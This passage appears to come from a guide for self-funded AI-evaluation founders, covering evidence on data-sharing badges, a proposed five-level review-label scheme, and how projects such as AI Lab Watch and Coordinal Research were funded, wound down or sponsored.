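| *Psychological Science*, with a badge | 46 | 100% | 83% |
| *Psychological Science* after January 2014, without a badge | 18 | 78% | 39% |
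| Journals that offered no badges | 37 | 41% | 16% |

These figures support one part of the case for labels. A badge with simple criteria, checked by an editor, was a better guide to whether the data were available than the authors' own statement. Authors who applied for a badge may have been more careful to begin with, but this matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the files will be there.

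It's less certain that the badges caused the rise in sharing. The journals weren't assigned at random, and *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* repeats a criticism that *Psychological Science* made four other changes at the same time. Some of the study's researchers worked at the Center for Open Science, which maintains the badges, so they had a stake in the result, but the team registered its plan in advance and published its data.

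The only randomised trial in this literature had a much less encouraging result. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020), in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, studied researchers who opted in when submitting a paper to the medical journal. One group received an email offering a badge for sharing data, and the other received a similar email without the offer. In the first group, 2 of 57 papers shared their data openly, compared with 2 of 54 in the second.

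The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. It planned for 171 papers per group but recruited only 80, and lost about 30% before the analysis, mostly because *BMJ Open* rejected the papers. The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.0, which is compatible with anything from a large drop to a large increase. But if the rate had jumped to 39%, as it did in psychology, about 22 papers in the first group would have had open data instead of two.

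Several differences might explain the gap. Medical researchers often can't publish patients' records, and more than half of the papers in both groups offered data only on request. An email to one author also encourages sharing less than a journal-wide policy with badges on other people's articles. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues mention two other studies that suggest the psychology result is less general. One found that the rise at *Psychological Science* stopped in 2016. The other, at the journal *Biostatistics*, linked badges to an increase of only 7.6% in data sharing and found no effect on code sharing.

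Badges might work better on self-funded projects than on medical researchers, because an AI evaluation usually has no patient data to protect and a founder without an employer needs a badge more than a professor does. But nobody seems likely to offer a founder a badge unasked, and neither study tested whether badges help readers judge research. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of American adults said they would trust findings more if the data were public. This shows that they favour openness, but most of them will presumably never open a dataset.

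A badge for open data means only that the data are available, so an article with one can still have results that don't hold up. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to recalculate the published numbers in 25 *Psychological Science* articles with the badge. The numbers in nine articles could be recalculated without the original researchers' help, and those in six more with it. The other ten articles were not fully reproducible, even though the original researchers helped with seven of them. The data were available, but the main obstacle was unclear descriptions of the analysis.

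### Marks that founders award themselves

A self-awarded mark has some value if readers can verify it. OpenSSF asks whether a project has a public bug tracker, and anyone can click on the link to check, so a false answer would be easy to expose. "Peer-reviewed" is harder to verify because it refers to something other people did, usually in private. Without a name or a link, readers can't tell whether the claim is true, and nobody can contradict it.

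A founder can therefore safely award their own labels for facts about the files, such as "code published" or "plan registered before the test", but labels about the quality of the work need to come from a named person other than the founder.

### Reviewers chosen by the author

F1000-type platforms have drawn criticism over who picks the reviewers. In 2016, the publishing executive Kent Anderson objected in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, to a new platform where authors would invite their own reviewers. He expected authors' friends to approve papers with little scrutiny, and thought reviewers would hesitate to reject something already online. A commenter replied that the reviews would be public, so anyone could spot a sloppy one, while most journals keep reviews secret.

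Both have a point. Publishing a lazy review exposes it to people who read it, but not to those who see only "3 approved". The damage is greatest if the author can also hide the failures. Suppose a founder sends a claim to three of the stricter reviewers from the example above, one after another, and publishes only the first pass. A sound claim gets at least one pass 99% of the time, and an unsound one 66% (1 − 0.7³). The label then raises a reader's confidence from 40% to about 50%, not 64%, even though each review was honest.

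F1000's platform was also less open to outsiders than its model suggests. Anderson reported that it accepted papers only from people who were affiliated with a research institution or had a medical degree or PhD, and that it had turned away an author with two master's degrees. If that rule still applied, many self-funded founders couldn't get its label.

### Labels that go out of date

ACM's badges changed meaning in 2020, when *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced that ACM was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences. A badge that had meant "another team used the authors' files" now meant "another team used its own", and vice versa. An older version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* says that ACM updated its earlier badges too, but a PDF downloaded in 2019 will still show the old badge. ACM introduced version numbers for its badges at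 the same time, so readers can look up which definition applies.

The evidence behind a label can also disappear. By late 2015 the Center for Open Science was considering what to do about badges whose data was no longer public.

An AI evaluation goes out of date faster than a psychology article because companies keep changing their models. The label should give the date of the test as well as the date of the review, since a recent review of an old test can make the findings look more current than they are.

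Statuses outside research become outdated in the same way. Near the top of the page, the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's website gives its tax status as "501(c)(3)", the American designation for tax-exempt charities. Further down, it describes the application as pending. Neither statement is dated, so a donor can't tell which is current.

### One reviewed report, five reports trusted

Readers easily assume that a label covers work nobody reviewed. Suppose a founder has published five reports with one main claim each, and the stricter reviewer has passed one. The reviewed claim has a 64% chance of being sound, and the other four still have about a 40% chance each, so a reader should expect about 2.2 of the five to be sound. Someone who sees "peer-reviewed research" at the top of the founder's website might apply the 64% to all five and expect 3.2.

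If one of a founder's five reports passes outside review, the other four may deserve slightly more trust than before, because a founder who did one test well probably has some skill. They could also deserve less, since a founder who can afford only one review will naturally submit the best report.

Readers can also mistake a label for evidence of a different kind of check. SafeAI's badge concerns software practices, but a buyer who sees "passing" beside the name of a safety tool may well think the tool has passed a safety test. The different versions of the ACM badges create a similar risk. EAPLS (2021), an association for research on programming languages, lets organisers of scientific events in its field use badges based on ACM's design. Each event follows its own review procedure and ACM takes no part, so similar badges can represent quite different amounts of checking.

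To limit this, a founder can put the label only on the report it applies to, not on the home page, grant applications or the founder's profile.

### A specimen scheme with five levels

The scheme below is an example for self-funded evaluations. It takes the version number and published reviews from F1000-type platforms, and the distinction between repeating a study with the author's files and repeating it from scratch from ACM.

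| Level | Label | What has happened | Evidence behind the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet reviewed | No outsider has checked the report | The founder's statement, with a date |
| 2 | Files checked | An outsider has confirmed that the code runs and that the prompts and transcripts are complete | A signed note from that person |
| 3 | Report reviewed | A competent outsider has read the method, results and conclusions | The full review |
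| 4 | Test rerun | An outsider has rerun a random sample of the founder's prompts | The new transcripts and scores |
| 5 | Independently repeated | Other people have tested the same claim with their own prompts and grading | Their report |

The level records which check took place, and the outcome goes beside it. A report whose results changed in the rerun would be labelled "level 4, different result", which is a worse outcome than a favourable level 3. If the level rose only after good outcomes, founders would still have the same incentive to hide bad ones.

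A full label might read: "Version 2, October 2026. Level 3 of 5: reviewed, with reservations. Reviewer suggested by one of the tested companies and paid $350. Not checked: human grading." The reviewer's name would link to the review, on a page that the founder can't edit. That page should also list the reviewer's ties to the founder, beside the usual conflict-of-interest statement.

Each level would require the ones below it, which makes the scheme easy to read but sometimes unfair. If someone reran a test but nobody reviewed the method, the report would stay at level 2, and a note would mention the rerun. ACM avoids this problem by keeping its badges separate, though readers then have to understand each one.

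A new version that changes any result would go back to level 1 until the reviewer confirmed that the earlier check still applied. Correcting a spelling mistake would not affect the level. If a company withdrew a tested model, the label would keep its level, with a note that nobody can rerun that part of the test.

With small changes, the scheme also works for projects that grade companies from public documents. At level 4, a second person would apply the founder's criteria to the same documents without seeing the first grades. At level 5, other people would choose their own criteria.

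Level 1 is free. At the prices in the spending plan described earlier, level 3 costs $350 and level 4 another $520. The person who reruns the test could check the files for level 2 at the same time. Level 5 is hard to get by paying for it, because someone else has to care enough about the claim to design a new test.

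## How projects close, continue or become organisations

When the only person running a project stops, nobody is left to correct its old scores, answer questions about the method or pay for the website. AI Lab Watch, a website where one person graded AI companies' safety practices, launched, received funding and then closed, all in about 17 months.

### AI Lab Watch, April 2024 to September 2025

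In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman posted three reading lists on AI policy and governance, including one of ideas for AI companies, on the Effective Altruism Forum. On April 30, 2024, he announced a website that graded AI companies. He said the project was unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated, and that he ran it alone, although someone else had done most of the web development. He asked for better criteria, collaborators, an institutional home and, more casually, job offers.

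Stein-Perlman hadn't settled what AI Lab Watch was for when he launched it. He had originally wanted public attention, realised weeks before the launch that he wasn't on track to get it, and published the site largely to learn from the response whether to continue. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he told a commenter that a version built for attention would need the backing of "a credible org" and scoring by "legible experts". He expected somebody else to build that version soon.

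Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take against extreme risks, grouped them into categories, and looked in public documents for evidence of each one. He weighted the criteria by how important they were for safety and how much they revealed about a company. Readers found problems within days. Several thought Google protected its systems better than the younger companies did, but the security scores did not reflect this. He had the same impression but knew of no objective criterion based on public information that would capture it. Others pointed out that some criteria required a company to keep its model's weights private, even if the model was weak enough to release safely. He agreed that this was a flaw.

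This was much better feedback than most unknown founders get from a forum, probably because regular readers already knew Stein-Perlman's posts. When a reader asked for a way to try other weights, he made a spreadsheet that anyone could copy and edit.

Stein-Perlman replaced the whole scorecard in May 2025. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) describes the content as redone from scratch and credits the site's design to Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong. On the same day, he used his blog to announce a second website, on the companies' own risk assessments. Two weeks later, he argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly didn't support their claims.

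### How much the scores depended on judgement

The new scorecard covered seven companies. Stein-Perlman called its weights and scores "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. One reader asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, would mean. Another asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its founder disliked them. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design.

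The published figures allow a rough test of how much the weights mattered. In five categories, two of the companies scored as follows:

| Category | One company | Another company |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 44% | 29% |
| Preparing for models that scheme | 4% | 8% |
| Safety research | 70% | 52% |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 14% | 4% |
| Protecting model weights and code | 3% | 5% |

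With equal weights, the first company averages 27% and the second about 20%. The second does better on scheming and on protecting its model weights, but those two categories would need about 83% of the total weight for it to overtake the first. So a reader could disagree quite strongly with Stein-Perlman's weights and still accept this ranking. The individual scores are less reliable, because one person produced them all from the same documents. No company scored above 5% for protecting its model weights, and with scores that low, the difference between two companies may depend on a single sentence in a policy.

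The site's influence is hard to measure. An index of the blog Astral Codex Ten lists two mentions of it in 2025. One cited Stein-Perlman's argument that the trust meant to hold Anthropic to its mission might be powerless. His post making that argument had slightly more votes on the Effective Altruism Forum than the site's launch announcement, so his articles may have reached people whom the scores did not. It is unknown whether any company changed a practice because of the articles or the scores.

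One commenter on the new scorecard had mistaken Stein-Perlman for an Anthropic employee with a similar name, and had wondered why someone at Anthropic would run a site comparing AI companies. Another reader complained that the site gave no information about its founder's credentials. A short biography would have solved both problems.

### Money came, and the project stopped anyway

AI Lab Watch eventually got money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $371,000 for it, with Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity. The fund had awarded $170,000 of this in advance, and its totals imply that it had already paid that part. The other $201,000 is less certain, because the fund warns that some recommendations may never become final grants. The fund recommended more for this one-person project than for SaferAI ($311,000), an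 organisation that rates the same kind of companies.

The fund's process probably helped, because the recommenders who assess applications don't have to agree, and projects that excite at least one of them are generally favoured. Recommenders in two of the three tracks put money towards AI Lab Watch, while those in the third, and a simulated recommender that averages everyone's views, added none. An unusual project may have a better chance under this process than with a committee that has to reach a consensus.

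The grant came from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, which was one of the companies Stein-Perlman wrote about most. The project did not have this conflict while it was unfunded. Stein-Perlman published his sharpest post about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in May 2024, before the grant, so the post is not evidence of whether the money changed anything.

In September 2025, a few months after the rebuild, Stein-Perlman put a notice on the homepage saying that he no longer maintained the site but "may return or hand it off to someone else in the future." His last post, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), covered the companies' lobbying, including a new political fund that supposedly had more than $100 million.

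The notice gives no reason. Lack of money seems unlikely, since $170,000 would cover 17 months at $10,000 a month. By October Stein-Perlman was writing about political donations, and he now describes his work as research on priorities for philanthropy. He may have decided, as the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund did, that other work was more valuable. Nobody else at AI Lab Watch was in a position to take over, so a grant would not have kept the project going if he preferred to do something else.

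### Coordinal and grants that are too small

Money played a larger part in the end of Coordinal Research, whose $1 million bid to Coefficient Giving failed. It was building a platform where researchers could ask AI agents to repeat a published experiment with some change. The agents would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. Coordinal wasn't strictly an evaluation project, but it depended on the same few funders.

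Its founder left a machine-learning job in 2024 and, with a partner, spent much of the first half of 2025 on unsuccessful grant applications. An investor then provided $125,000. By the founder's account, more than half of a sum that size goes to computing and contractors, and the rest can pay two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. While waiting for grant decisions, the founder spent $5,000 a month of personal savings, so a six-month wait cost $30,000.

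Coordinal's founder concluded that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because it keeps a project going without letting it finish anything. For example, a project might need $120,000 to produce a result that would persuade a large funder. A founder with $40,000 in savings who receives a $30,000 grant might carry on until all $70,000 is gone and still have nothing to show a funder. If the grant-maker had said no, the founder might have stopped with their savings intact.

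The argument applies to some evaluations much better than others. A $5,000 grant can pay for a complete, published result from the simple test described earlier, which needs $1,600 of model use. The same grant would cover only a quarter of one model's run on Epoch's Erdős benchmark at the spending limit. The size of the grant matters less than whether it pays for something other people can use if no more money comes. Manifund's minimum funding goal helps if the founder sets it at the cost of a finished result rather than the smallest sum donors seem likely to give.

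More money might not have saved Coordinal. The founder parted with two successive partners, and a friend who tried the platform couldn't work out how to use it. AI companies kept releasing tools that duplicated parts of it. In early 2026 the founder spent about $30,000 on computing and, within a month, raised the platform's average score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624. Outsiders could understand a result like that, and the founder thinks it should have come six to ten months sooner. The original $125,000 would have paid for that work, so the project's trouble was partly how it spent its time.

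Coefficient Giving turned down the $1 million budget in April 2026, citing too little research experience. The company is now dormant, but the investor's agreement remains in force and will apply again if the company restarts. The founder had created the company in one day, but separating from a partner who owned half of it was slow and needed care. The founder now suspects it might have been better to have no organisation and to rely on personal funding and a loose affiliation, with far less administration.

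### Fiscal sponsorship

Under a fiscal sponsorship agreement with the founder, a charity receives the grant, keeps the accounts and pays the project's bills. Many of these charities keep a percentage of the grant. A charity that kept 8% would take about $30,000 of a $371,000 grant. The founder gets access to funders that can't easily pay individuals, and avoids running a company.

Legally, the money normally belongs to the host charity, which has to make sure the project spends it on charitable work. The charity can therefore refuse an expense, and it may want to see any report that could get it sued before the project publishes it. A founder who used to decide alone what to publish should settle how much say the charity has in the agreement, before the first grant arrives. The charity doesn't normally review the research, so readers shouldn't take its name on a grant as a sign that it has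 checked the results.

In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended funding for several individual researchers, to be paid through host organisations. It recommended $258,000 through Lightcone Infrastructure for John Wentworth, who wrote the 2021 guide to independent research mentioned earlier and was still working without an institute of his own. Ashgro, a charity that hosts AI safety projects, was to receive all or part of the money for eight of the round's recommendations.

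Some projects use a host temporarily before becoming independent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends funding the AI Futures Project through a charity called Epistea, the research group Timaeus through Ashgro, and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative through Lightcone. A year later, all three were to receive their money in their own names. Other projects stay with a host for longer, even with substantial funding. The AI Policy Institute used the same host in both years, although its 2025 recommendation was more than $1.6 million.

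A host can also close. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the Meridian Institute, which had managed the forum's research fund of more than $10 million, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The fund had the backing of four large AI companies and several foundations, and it survived. A solo founder would have to find another host without access to the project's money, so the hosting agreement should state where the money and the project's files go if the host closes.

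### Growing inside another organisation

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on alignment. The team ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude there, then became a separate organisation in late 2023. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $200,000 each for METR and ARC.

A team that starts this way can hire people and build up a record before it has a board, accounts or donors of its own. It is tied more closely to its parent than a sponsored project is to its host, because the parent employs the staff and can change their work. Readers also judge the team by the parent's reputation, which can help or hurt it. Most self-funded founders cannot take this route, because an organisation has to want the project first. Stein-Perlman publicly asked for an organisation to take on his project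 when he launched it, but the only support he is known to have received is a host for his grant and help with design.

### Incorporating with donors' money

AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, raised $7.5 million, about 20 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AI Lab Watch. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher, and donors could judge him by his long public record before the institute had published anything. A founder without such a record usually has to produce results before asking for money, as Coordinal's founder learned.

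An organisation with staff can also run out of money suddenly, because salaries continue between grants. The 2024 round recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later asked readers for donations, warning that the group would otherwise have to shut down within 30 days. A group with several salaries to pay usually can't get through a slow year by doing client work, the way one person with savings can.

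Some funders now push organisations to find other donors. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered part of its money as matching pledges, which it pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. METR could get up to $428,000 this way, at one dollar for each outside dollar. FAR.AI chose a rate of 25 cents per dollar, so it would have to raise almost $2.9 million from others to collect its full $719,000. Applicants who accepted pledges got a boost in the fund's calculations, but the arrangement favours applicants who already have donors. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, with $1,900 in yearly donations, would have received only $7,600 in matching money even at the most generous rate, four dollars for each outside dollar.

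### Selling services

Investors and clients can support a project that donors won't, but they may change what it does. Founders working on AI safety at the startup programme Coordinal joined found that investors mostly wanted security software. To raise large sums, founders had to give up much of their original safety aim.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, worried that being paid by AI companies would give it an incentive to please them. It started as a sponsored project of the research charity Rethink Priorities, and donors were still supporting it through that arrangement in 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $251,000. Apollo later tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Even when unpaid, such work depends on good relations with the companies, as METR's does.

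A small project can sell other services, such as training or tests, to businesses that use AI but don't build it. These clients benefit from honest criticism of the models. But a founder who spends four days a week on clients has only one left for the public evaluation, and after a year or two the project may have become a consultancy with an outdated benchmark.

### Registering as an auditor

AB 1405, a California bill, would create a state register of AI auditors, while the Illinois audit law described earlier places its duty on developers. A founder who tests a public model through a paid account and publishes the scores is probably not an auditor under either measure, because no developer has hired them.

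A founder who does want audit work may find enrolling easier than carrying out the audits. Auditing a large developer takes a lot of time and involves handling confidential documents, interviewing staff and carrying enough insurance to cover a mistake. If one audit took 1,500 hours, a full-time founder could complete only one a year, and a single AI company would supply most of their income. The developer would also have to trust that a founder with ten months of savings would be available the following year.

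A narrower role seems more realistic, such as running one specialised test as a subcontractor to a larger auditor. A founder can also stay out of the system and avoid calling the work an audit, as METR did with its early pilots. If a register does open to individuals, an entry on it, much like an arXiv endorsement, would mean only that the person met the conditions for entry, not that anyone had checked their tests.

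### Closing so that others can use the work

A founder can do most of the preparation for closing while the project is still running, at little cost. The most urgent job is to save the transcripts, because nobody can collect them again once a company has retired the model. A copy on the founder's website disappears when the founder stops paying for hosting. The Open Science Framework or a similar archive can hold the transcripts, prompts, code and grades together, with a licence that lets others reuse them. A project that grades companies should also keep dated copies of the policies it read, since companies edit them.

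Each release of the data needs a version number, a date and a list of changes. When Stein-Perlman redid all of AI Lab Watch in 2025, the new scorecard replaced the old one. If a company's score rose between the two, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the company improved or the criteria changed. To find out, they would have to apply one year's criteria to the other year's documents, which is only possible if both have survived.

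The closing notice should carry a date and appear on every page that shows a score. Stein-Perlman's notice on the homepage is clear, but people also reach a project by other routes. *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, still listed his blog as active and weekly nine months after its last issue. A copy of the homepage at an unrelated web address includes the notice only because somebody made the copy after September 2025. If each score has its assessment date beside it, readers can see how out of date the score is, even in an old copy.

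Finding a successor is harder than archiving files, because the founder may never have written down much of the method. When the scores are largely judgement calls, a successor needs to know how the founder decided the doubtful cases. The founder can write down a dozen of those decisions and the reasons for them, then ask a possible successor to grade one company without seeing the existing grades. Large differences between the two sets of grades show which rules are still unwritten. The exercise would also count as a rerun under the labelling scheme described earlier, so the project benefits even if the person never takes over.

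The founder should name the successor publicly and agree with them on who gets the website, the accounts and any unspent grant money. The host or funder may have to approve the transfer of that money. The successor needs to publish their own conflicts of interest, since the founder's list no longer applies. If nobody is willing to take over, the founder can say so in the closing notice and invite others to continue the work under a new name, so that readers don't trust a stranger's scores because of the founder's reputation.
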